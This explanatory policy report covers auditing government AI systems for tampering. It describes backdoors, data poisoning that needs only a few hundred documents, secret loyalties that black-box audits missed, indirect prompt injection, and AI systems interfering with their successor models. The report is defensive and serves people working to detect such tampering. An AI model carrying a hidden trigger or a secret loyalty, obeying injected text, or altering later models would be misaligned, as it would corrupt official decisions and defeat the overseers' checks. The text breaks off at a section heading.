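# Testing and auditing government AI systems for tampering and hidden manipulation

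## What integrity means for a government AI system

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, analyse intelligence, write software and support military operations. Many of these systems run on a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the patterns in a very large body of examples. An engineer who opens the file of weights sees only these numbers, not written rules. Someone who secretly alters the weights, or the instructions and data around them, may influence thousands of official decisions a day without leaving anything for an ordinary code review to find.

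Tampering is any secret or unauthorised change to a model, its data, its instructions or the software that runs it. A system has integrity if no such change affects its behaviour. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. US law defines integrity more broadly, as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reproduces the statutory text in its glossary entry for *information security*. A change can be improper without being secret or unauthorised, which matters when the people who misuse a system also approve changes to it.

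The same statute lists integrity alongside confidentiality (who may see information) and availability (whether people can reach a system when they need it). A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and an attacker who floods a data centre with traffic reduces availability, but neither alters the agency's model or corrupts its decisions. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. They note that outages immediately cost suppliers money and that the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but they knew of no equivalent for tampering.

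Accuracy and fairness are easy to confuse with integrity, since a wrong decision looks the same to the claimant whatever caused it. But integrity depends on what has been done to a system, and poor outputs are at best a clue to that. In *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) reports that Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said some staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs report incorrect information from claims-processing tools. Such errors can occur without tampering. In Britain, the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents on a model that scores almost a million requests a year for benefit advances. According to the group in Computer Weekly, the documents show "consistent, statistically significant bias", which is a failure of fairness but quite possibly unintentional. A tampered system can also do well on both accuracy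 and fairness. Someone who diverts twelve claims out of 20,000 lowers accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points, too little to show up in a routine check.

### The parts of a release

An agency can't tell whether a system has changed until it has defined the version to compare it against. That version, called a release, is the exact set of weights, system prompt, settings, connected data and software that the agency tested and approved together.

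A change to the weights can alter anything the model does. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude edits, which tend to leave visible damage, than about an attacker training a poisoned model elsewhere and substituting it for the real one. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before a request. Adding one sentence that instructs the model to treat a certain kind of claim as suspicious would redirect every claim of that kind without any training. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious prompt could also contain the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour already in the weights. Testing the weights with the old prompt would not reveal that behaviour, so the system's parts need to be approved together.

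The settings include how random the outputs are and, in many systems, how confident the model must be before a case skips human review. Lowering that threshold lets more cases skip review without any change to the model. The connected data are the records and guidance documents that the software fetches for each request. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning attributes many weaknesses of language models to the fact that they receive data and instructions through the same channel. A sentence in a fetched document can therefore work as a command, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Finally, the software assembles each request, runs the model and passes on the answer, so a change to the software can replace the answer after the model has produced it. If the model works as an agent, meaning that it carries out steps with tools such as a database or a command line, a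 corrupted input can lead to bad actions as well as bad answers.

### One claim through the example agency

A hypothetical agency licenses a language model from a supplier and uses it to sort 20,000 benefit claims a day. The model sends each claim to fast approval, ordinary review or fraud investigation. The scale is realistic. In *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) describes a service it runs that processes about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day and flags people who may need urgent help.

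A man who can no longer work after an injury applies to the agency. His claim passes these points, and someone could interfere at each of them:

1. Months before he applies, the supplier trains the model. An attacker could poison it, that is, place harmful examples in the training data to change what it learns, as a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories.
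2. The supplier delivers the weights, and later the updates. Someone on either side could swap the file.
3. The man sends a form and a doctor's letter. Anyone who handles the letter, the claimant included, could add text that works as an instruction to the model.
4. The software fetches his earlier records and the current benefit rules. A clerk or an intruder with permission to edit either could change the outcome from there.
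5. The software adds the system prompt and applies the settings, which an administrator could have altered that morning.
6. The model produces a category and a short reason. If the weights contain a hidden behaviour, it acts here.
7. The software passes the category to a queue and could substitute another on the way.
8. A caseworker reads the reason and decides whether to follow it. Someone could slant the reason, or shrink this step until it means little.
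9. The system adds an entry to its audit trail, the record of what it did, who used or changed it, and when. Someone could delete or rewrite the entry.

Caseworker review is a weaker safeguard against upstream problems than agencies often suggest. An information technology official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Even with full staffing, caseworkers see claims one at a time. A hidden rule that misdirected one claim in a hundred would affect 200 people a day and 6,000 a month, but any single caseworker would see only a handful of those claims, each with a plausible reason attached.

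### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by what the attacker wants from the model. Sabotage makes the model less capable, slower or less reliable. At the example agency, backlogs would grow and errors would spread across all kinds of claim, and ordinary performance monitoring would have a fair chance of detecting the problem. They think states have little reason for sabotage yet, but expect that to change as AI becomes central to weapons. Subversion, which takes several forms, makes the model serve someone else while it continues to do its job.

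The simplest kind of tampering is systematic bias, where someone plants a slant that appears whenever a particular subject comes up. For example, a model might favour the Chinese Communist Party and skew the policy discussions and intelligence assessments of every official who relies on it. Because the slant is always present, evaluators can find it by asking many questions on the subject, though they may disagree about what a neutral answer would have been.

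A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe a military drone that works normally in trials but fails to engage any target with a certain visual marker. Trials that don't include the marker would not reveal the fault.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, the principal. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* adds the condition that operators, auditors and users do not know about it. If a supplier openly documents whose interests its model favours, regulators, customers and the public can object. An example in government would be an advisory system that quietly favours the chief executive of the company that built it when advising on procurement, appointments and investigations. Such a system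 would have no fixed trigger phrase or fixed output that reveals the loyalty.

The line between the last two forms is not sharp. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place them on a spectrum. At one end, a fixed trigger produces a fixed response. In the middle, a narrow secret loyalty favours one principal under limited conditions. At the far end, the model looks for openings in any situation. Researchers have built examples of the first two, but the third is more conjectural. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might gain them in the near future. An attacker also might not be able to train such a loyalty reliably. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains that training often instils something other than what the trainer intended. For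 example, models that researchers trained only on insecure computer code endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans, and a failure that visible would defeat an attacker's purpose.

### Who might tamper

Banerjee and Aarne name nation-states as the likeliest attackers, followed by insiders and by terrorist organisations, which they expect to manage little beyond crude poisoning of public data. They add AI systems with goals of their own. They leave out criminals who want money, on the ground that other crimes pay better. That may hold for the developer of a frontier model, but it fits a benefits agency badly, since the example system helps decide who gets paid, and a fraud ring would need only one bribed administrator. Adapted to the agency, the list looks like this:

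| Who | What they can reach | Checks they could disable |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states | Public text that suppliers collect for training; internal networks, through intrusion or recruited staff | Data filters, once they learn how these work; signatures, if they steal the keys |
| Supplier staff | Training data, weights, updates | Data filters, internal tests, training records |
| Supplier executives | All of that, plus authority over security rules | Access controls, internal reviews, the scope of outside audits |
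| Agency insiders | System prompt, settings, connected data, logs | Human review, alerts, logging |
| Political leaders | Officials who take their orders | The approval process, the auditors' mandate and budget |
| AI systems | Whatever their work requires, such as code, data or the training of a later model | Tests and monitors that they help to write or run |

The threat in the last row is more plausible than it sounds. Developers use models to write code and increasingly to build the next model, so a misaligned model would have the opportunity to interfere with its successor. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for US government work in August 2026, weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous digital attack. Such an attack falls short of rewriting an agency's model, but it is relevant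 to whether an AI system could act as an intruder.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, makes the case for listing leaders. A ruler who wants to break the law needs the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse. The paper argues that replacing them with AI systems could remove this check. A head of state might press for systems that put his orders first, which the paper calls singular loyalty and which can be open. A company executive would more likely need secrecy. He could direct an AI workforce to build a loyalty to himself into the next generation of models, those models could pass it to their successors, and a military might eventually buy one. The paper rates executives of AI projects as the greatest source of secret loyalties, ahead of foreign adversaries, because executives control the process that would have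 to expose those loyalties.

The coup scenarios are speculative, as the April 2025 paper describing them largely acknowledges. According to the paper, every risk factor it describes needs AI far more capable than existed then, and the first two also need governments and militaries to deploy it in key roles. The paper also judged that it would at that time be "very difficult" to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. A later Forethought essay, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, says the potential for catastrophe begins when AI matches human experts in AI research. But the reason for putting leaders on an auditor's list does not depend on any coup. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior people can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and pressure internal reviewers, and they include Volkswagen's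 cheating on emissions tests among their precedents. A minister or a chief executive can do these things even to a claims-sorting system with modest capabilities.

### Checks on files and checks on behaviour

Auditors can look for tampering in two broad ways, by checking whether the files are the approved ones or by examining what the model does.

The basic tool for checking files is the hash, a short value that a computer calculates from a file and that changes, for practical purposes, whenever the file changes. The agency records the hash of the weights on the day it approves a release. If it repeats the calculation a month later and gets the same value, it has the same file. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved the file. Neither method detects tampering that happened before the hash or signature was created. NIST's *Integrity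 authentication* entry defines the assurance as covering changes since someone created the signature, so if the supplier signs a model that an attacker has already poisoned, the signature is still valid. A correct file in storage also does not prove that the computer is running that file. Attestation helps with this problem by having the computer's hardware issue a signed report stating which software it has loaded.

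Auditors can check a system's behaviour with black-box or white-box tests. In a black-box test they use only inputs and outputs. They might submit pairs of invented claims that differ in a single detail and compare the results. In a white-box test they also examine the weights and internal computations, for instance to look for activity that appears only when a certain name does. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box tests alone are unlikely to uncover backdoors or secret loyalties, and they consider white-box methods more promising. In Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits, auditors who did not know the principal found nothing in the altered models. A clean result therefore means little unless readers know how thoroughly the auditors could examine the system. An assurance level is a grade for how much deception or error an audit could be expected to detect.

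### When the change is authorised

All file checks compare a system with a version somebody approved, so they are only as reliable as that approval. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a risk-assessment tool, much simpler than a language model, that could recommend detaining immigrants, releasing them or referring their cases to a supervisor. In 2017, ICE changed the tool so that it never recommended release. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said in a statement carried by Defense One (2018) that the change was meant to align ICE's processes with an executive order.

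The change affected outcomes even though officers still made the decisions. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used its suddenness to separate the tool's influence from other causes. He found that releases fell by about half, from around 10 percent of all decisions to around 5 percent. Officers kept following recommendations to detain at nearly the same rate, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release.

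If an auditor had run every tamper check on the altered tool, the hash would have matched the approved version, the signature would have been genuine, and a complete audit trail would have led to an official with the authority to make the change. The change did not meet the definition of tampering, but that does not settle whether it was proper. Lawyers raised that question in a class action over detention in New York, where the plaintiffs used records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to show that the release rate among people the government itself rated low-risk had dropped from about 47 percent to 3 percent. That fall is much steeper than the one Hausman found, but it concerns one field office and a narrower group, and the tool may not account for all of it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Velesaca v. Decker*, the government denied that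 it had a no-release policy but acknowledged that such a policy would conflict with immigration law, at least without formal rule-making. In 2020 the judge found a "clear and substantial likelihood" that the plaintiffs could show the policy existed, and ordered a return to individual assessments.

To catch this kind of abuse, an auditor has to keep comparing the approved behaviour with the law and following the decisions themselves. A 2022 settlement required individual decisions. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged a breach, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* entry on the case. They said the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025.

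## Decide which systems need strict checks and what the rules require

Strict checks take money and skilled staff, and a large government runs too many AI systems to examine all of them closely. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and marked 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact. Legal categories like "high-impact" are a useful start, but they mostly concern what happens when a system makes mistakes. Someone who tampers with a system can choose which mistakes it makes, so an agency also has to ask who would gain from controlling it.

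### A procedure for classifying a system

An agency should classify each use separately, because the same model may draft newsletters in one office and refusal letters in another. For each use, it answers five questions:

1. How much harm could one altered output do? The agency should take the worst output an attacker could plausibly produce, which may be much worse than the average error.
2. How many decisions could the alteration affect before someone noticed? This is the number of decisions a day, times the share affected, times the days until discovery. At the example agency, a hidden rule that misdirected one claim in a thousand would affect 20 people a day, or 1,800 if nobody found it for 90 days.
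3. Could the agency undo the harm? It would need to identify the affected cases as well as repair them. Back payment restores a claimant's money, but not the flat he lost while waiting for it.
4. How many bad outputs do human reviewers catch? The agency can measure this by putting some wrong recommendations into caseworkers' queues, with safeguards for the claimants, and counting how many the caseworkers overrule.
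5. What would control of the system be worth to someone? A fraud ring, a foreign intelligence service and a minister facing an election would each give a different answer.

A system needs strict checks if one altered output could kill or seriously injure someone, take away a person's liberty or do other grave harm that nobody can undo. It also needs them if one altered output could do serious but repairable harm and either the alteration could reach many people or an attacker would have a clear motive. This rule is better than adding the answers up as scores, which would let a small number of decisions offset a lethal error. The agency should decide in advance what counts as many, say 100 people, so that nobody can change the threshold to suit a favoured project. Human review can exempt a system from strict checks only if the harm is repairable and the agency has measured how well the review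 works. It needs to be measured because officers may simply follow an altered tool, as the ICE case showed.

| | Benefit claims system | Office drafting assistant | Military targeting aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one altered output | Lost income or a fraud investigation | A poor or slanted draft | Deaths |
| Decisions affected | Up to 20,000 a day | Many drafts, few decisions | Possibly few |
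| Can the agency undo it? | Partly | Usually | No |
| Human review | Caseworkers with little time | The author reads the draft | An officer, perhaps under fire |
| Value to an attacker | High for fraud rings | Low in routine work | Very high for an enemy state |
| Result | Strict | Ordinary | Strict |

The drafting assistant's classification is the least certain of the three. If a minister's staff start using the assistant for policy advice, a foreign state would have good reason to slant its output, and the slant could influence decisions that nobody traces back to a draft. If the agency connects the assistant to email and case files, the assistant can also act on what it reads. The agency should classify it again after either change.

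### Rules for US civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that sets management policy for federal agencies, issued the two main memoranda on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how they buy it. Both were still on the White House's list of memoranda in mid-2026.

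Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects such things as someone's rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that deciding benefit claims and detecting benefit fraud qualify, and a system can still qualify if a human reviews its output. Agencies can still dispute whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision. The example agency might argue that its caseworkers decide and the model only sorts claims, but it would have to put this in writing, notify its chief AI officer and publish a summary of its reasons.

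Agencies have an incentive to read the high-impact category narrowly. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact. Yet the government's own personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for high-impact uses, and must stop any use that does not comply. They must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals, and collect feedback. Some of these requirements help with integrity, because agencies must design monitoring to detect changes after deployment, plan for reassessment after significant modifications, and have an employee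 who did not help develop the system review the impact assessment.

The testing duty is weaker. An agency without access to the model may query it and observe the outputs, or give its test data to the supplier and collect the results. The second option would let a dishonest supplier prepare for the test or invent the results. M-25-22 is stricter, since the data an agency uses for independent evaluations should be inaccessible to the supplier and as close as possible to the data in real use. An agency that suspects tampering should follow M-25-22.

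M-25-21 also allows two exceptions. A chief AI officer may waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify it again each year. The same officer must also promote AI adoption, which is an awkward combination. Pilot programmes are exempt if the officer certifies them and they are of "limited scale and duration", but M-25-21 gives no figure for either. A three-month pilot covering a tenth of the example agency's claims would affect about 180,000 of them.

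M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, and a senior official must authorise it to operate before deployment. The rules are weaker for updates. Agencies need only *consider* requiring notice before a supplier adds new features or components, and OMB encourages them to demand that a new version meet performance standards first. Unless the example agency negotiates stricter terms, its supplier could replace the weights without telling anyone. The contract should therefore require notice of every change to the release, however minor the supplier thinks it is.

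M-25-22 may not cover a drafting assistant. OMB excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, but says the memo would probably cover a word processor that people use mainly for its AI.

OMB has since added some documentation duties and removed others. Its December 2025 memorandum on unbiased AI requires agencies to obtain model and system cards from suppliers, with details of training, risk mitigation and evaluation scores, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. A month later, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded the government-wide rules for software suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices. Agencies may still ask for that declaration, or for a list of a product's software components, but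 they no longer have to.

### Rules for defence and intelligence

Neither memorandum covers AI used as part of a national security system, a legal category that includes weapons and military command systems. The targeting aid, the most dangerous of the three examples, therefore comes under separate rules, many of which the government is still writing.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the defence authorisation act Congress passed for 2026, gave the Defense Department until June 2026 to form an assessment team, until June 2027 to complete a standard framework, and until January 2028 to assess all its major AI systems. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and documentation of how developers built each model. The team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use.

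The definition of a major system leaves out dangerous systems that have few users. To qualify, a system must be in operational use, affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm, and have at least 500 users in the department each year. A targeting aid with 60 trained operators would not qualify, while a personnel tool with 5,000 users might. The section does not prevent the department from assessing smaller systems, and the department should assess those that can help kill people.

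Another provision of the act, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), deals more directly with tampering. It gave the department 180 days to adopt an AI security policy, which must cover data poisoning, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access, according to Legis1. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek or from countries including China and Russia, with case-by-case waivers. The ban addresses only one source of tampering, since a domestic supplier can also have a compromised insider. Intelligence agencies are exempt from OMB's minimum practices, but Lawfare reports that section 6603 orders risk-based testing standards for their common uses of AI.

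In June 2026 the president issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It directs agencies to ensure that nobody, including suppliers, can without prior approval disable, degrade or modify AI that American troops depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This rule would prohibit silent updates to such AI, even those that M-25-22 would permit in a benefits office.

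### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies many systems by purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help public authorities decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An EU version of the example system would very probably count as high-risk. Systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks are excepted unless they profile people, which is hard to avoid when selecting claimants for fraud investigation. An ordinary drafting assistant is not on the list, and the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as the targeting aid.

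Article 15 gives providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them, three related duties:

- On accuracy, they must reach an appropriate level and state the level and the measures they used in the instructions.
- On robustness, the system has to cope with errors and faults, for instance through backups, and a system that keeps learning must not reinforce its own biased outputs.
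- On cybersecurity, it has to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent and detect poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause errors.

This is the most direct legal duty against tampering that would apply to a benefits system. However, the phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers a foreign hacker but is a poor fit for a supplier's chief executive. "Where appropriate" leaves the choice of measures largely to the provider, and Article 15 names no particular test. The Act also lets the provider of a benefits system carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

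The EU has also delayed these duties. The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses such as benefits, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 to give companies more time, because the technical standards were not ready. Until the rules apply, an agency that wants the protections of Article 15 has to write them into its contracts.

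### Security controls and standards

US agencies already have a detailed catalogue of security controls, NIST's SP 800-53. Each control is a requirement, often with blanks for the agency to fill in, and NIST groups controls into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology by selecting controls, filling in blanks and adding guidance. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* (COSAiS stands for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) proposes overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

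The outline that NIST (2026) released in January for predictive AI includes a worked entry for AC-06, least privilege, and proposes SI-07 on integrity and SR-04 on provenance among many other controls. At the example agency, they would work like this:

- AC-06 limits access to what each person or program needs. NIST's draft guidance extends this to models and data pipelines as well as users. The claims model could then read a claimant's file but not edit the benefit rules, and the clerk who edits the rules could not touch the weights.
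- SI-07 requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information, and a planned response when they find one. The agency chooses which files to cover. It should list the weights, system prompt, settings and benefit rules, compare their hashes with the approved values, and stop automatic approvals if any value differs. An agency that lists only its conventional software could satisfy the control while leaving the weights unchecked.
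- SR-04 requires a documented history of components and data. It covers the period before the first hash, when SI-07 has nothing to compare, but a false history from the supplier would defeat it.

SI-07 is already in the moderate baseline, so agencies can apply it to a model without waiting for the overlay. SR-04 is not in any of the standard baselines, so an agency has to choose to add it.

None of the overlays is final. NIST planned to publish formal drafts of the overview and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. In October, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only a 2025 concept paper and the January outline. NIST renamed the page because a September executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that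 the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The outline assumes that AI systems have a moderate security impact, which is too low for a targeting aid. NIST has asked for comments on that assumption.

Suppliers may offer certificates under international standards instead. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI (its policies, responsibilities and ways of handling risk), and ISO/IEC 27001 does the same for information security. A certificate shows that an auditor found those processes in place, not that anyone looked for a backdoor in the model the agency is buying. The ISO/IEC 24029 series is closer to a technical test because it describes ways to assess how a neural network responds to disturbed inputs, but a backdoored model can respond well to every input that lacks its trigger. The European standards body ETSI has published baseline security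 requirements for AI, EN 304 223, under which developers release hashes of the model components they share, and an agency can use these to check a delivery. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

### Whether strict rules are worth the delay

The current US administration thinks the burden of earlier rules outweighed their benefits. OMB called the old supplier declarations "unproven and burdensome", and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from governance first to speed first. The argument for speed is serious. If the example system gets money to an injured man three weeks sooner, every month of extra testing leaves many people like him waiting. Procedures also accumulate. Caputo notes that a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to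 change one number.

Supporters of stricter rules emphasise attacks that ordinary software checks miss. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that weaknesses in hardware and supply chains could easily let an adversary manipulate military AI. Others worry more about the government itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum, NSPM-11, only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Congress seems to want both speed and caution. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

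The delay from strict checks depends largely on how often the system changes. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $300,000. If the release stays the same for six months, the example agency spreads that cost over 3.6 million claims, at about 8 cents each. If the supplier updates the model every week, the cost rises to more than $2 a claim, and the testers may never catch up. Caputo proposes that only a material change to a model should trigger new legal process, and OMB's rule on significant modifications has a similar effect. Both make sense for changes that the supplier discloses, but a secret change can't trigger either one, and an attacker would try to make a change look trivial.

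The complaint about burdens is therefore strongest against paperwork and repeated full evaluations, and weak against automated checks. Recalculating the hash of a model file takes minutes and doesn't delay claims, so an agency can do it after every update and reserve the expensive tests for new weights, new uses and unexplained changes.

The table compares the main tasks with the published rules. No rule in it yet specifically requires the last four.

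| Task | US civilian agencies | US defence | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the use | Required | Framework due June 2027 | Set largely by the Act's list |
| Test before use | Required for high-impact uses; outputs alone suffice | Framework due June 2027 | From December 2027 for benefits |
| Guard against poisoned data | No specific duty | Section 1512 policy | From December 2027, where appropriate |
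| Control supplier updates | Notice is optional | Prior approval if troops depend on the AI | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| Check files for changes | SI-07, for files the agency lists | Security controls apply; AI policy under section 1512 | No named method |
| Search for backdoors and secret loyalties | No specific duty | Not yet specified | No named test |
| Examine weights and internal computations | No duty | Not yet specified | No general duty on agencies |
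| Prove that the tested release is the one running | No specific duty | Not yet specified | No named method |
| Commission an audit from outside both agency and supplier | No; an internal reviewer suffices | Not yet specified | No, for benefits systems |

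## Check where the model and its data came from

A hash can reveal only changes made after someone calculates it. To check the months before that, when the supplier collected data, bought examples from contractors and trained the model, the agency depends on provenance, the record of where a model and its data came from and who handled them. In a blog post that preceded his report with Aarne, Banerjee describes model provenance as signed metadata on how a developer trained a model and on what data, with verified hashes at each stage. An agency is most likely to get this record if it asks before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

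### Evidence to obtain before buying

For each kind of evidence, the agency can check some of it and has to take the rest on trust.

| Subject | What to ask for | What the agency or its auditor can check | What remains the supplier's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer, base model, hash and signature | That the delivered files match | That nobody altered the weights before signing |
| Training data | Sources, collection dates, dataset hashes | A sample of sources and files | That the list is complete |
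| Fine-tuning data | Who wrote the examples and who approved them | A sample, and interviews with contractors | That the supplier used this data and no other |
| Synthetic data | The model that generated each sample | Whether that model has a record of its own | That no other model contributed |
| Software | Names, versions and hashes of components | The delivered software, by scanning it | What ran during training |
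| Staff access | Who can change data, filters and weights | The list, against the access system and its logs | That nobody shared an account or bypassed the system |
| Checkpoints | Signed hashes and test results from each main stage | Signatures, and the files if the supplier opens them | That each checkpoint grew out of the one before |

Fine-tuning data needs careful checking, even though there is less of it than other training data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to turn a general model into a useful assistant or to fit it to one task. Banerjee and Aarne point out that outsiders can poison public web data, whereas most fine-tuning data is private, so an attacker would need inside access. They also think developers probably vet it less carefully. An agency should therefore ask how many people can edit these examples, and whether any of them can do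 it alone.

Checkpoints are snapshots of the weights that a developer saves during training. A developer could save one at every step, along with the data used in that step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. A model with 5 trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes, so saving the weights at each of 100,000 steps would take a million terabytes, before counting the data. An auditor usually can't repeat the training and compare the results, because two runs on the same data rarely end with identical weights. Signed checkpoints from the main stages of training are a reasonable compromise. They narrow down when tampering could have happened, but they don't prove that none happened in between.

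### What a usable inventory contains

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a piece of software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidelines on what buyers can reasonably expect in one for AI. The guidelines group the elements into seven clusters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. They are voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis thinks they could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). A broader set of minimum elements followed in July. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) applies them to all software, including AI, and advises organisations buying software to request an inventory. The Australian Cyber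 Security Centre (2026) adds that AI systems may need further elements.

An agency should be able to use its inventory to check whether a newly reported problem affects its model. Suppose researchers discover that someone poisoned a public collection of medical letters in March. If the example agency's inventory gives each dataset's name, version, source, collection date and hash, staff can find out within minutes whether their model was trained on the affected version. If the entry reads only "publicly available and licensed data", they would have to ask the supplier and wait for an answer. The inventory also has to list which component each dataset went into, and the supplier has to update it with every release.

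Even a complete inventory would not show that a dataset had been poisoned, because it would list the dataset by name like any other. The supplier also writes the inventory, and nobody can check it by reconstructing the full training data from the model's weights. The contract should therefore give an auditor access to the records behind the entries, at the supplier's premises if necessary, and set a penalty for false entries.

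### How many poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives strong reason to doubt that an auditor could make up for missing records by inspecting the data directly. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights), and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They tested a crude, easily measured behaviour in which the model was meant to write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, and then produce gibberish.

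The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of outputs, roughly how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

Model size hardly affected how many poisoned documents an attack needed. The largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet 250 documents were enough for both. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be 260 million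 tokens, while the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

This makes random inspection nearly useless. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training data held about 260 million documents. An auditor who read a million of them at random would come across one poisoned document on average, with a 38% chance of seeing none, and would still have to recognise any that appeared.

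The experiments do not show that 250 documents could make a model favour a fraud ring. Souly and colleagues tested narrow behaviours and leave open whether complex ones need more data. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small compared with the models governments now buy.

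There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, and some of it is disputed. Banerjee and Aarne report that Pliny the Liberator poisoned DeepSeek R1, but the evidence they cite is an account that Pliny co-wrote. In an earlier post, Banerjee described a different case, in which the training data for the model Grok 4 included so many of Pliny's published prompts for bypassing safeguards that his name alone came to work as a trigger. Banerjee considered this an accident and knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories. Both accounts suggest that public text can plant a trigger in a commercial model, but only the DeepSeek case would be an attack.

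### What a filter can remove

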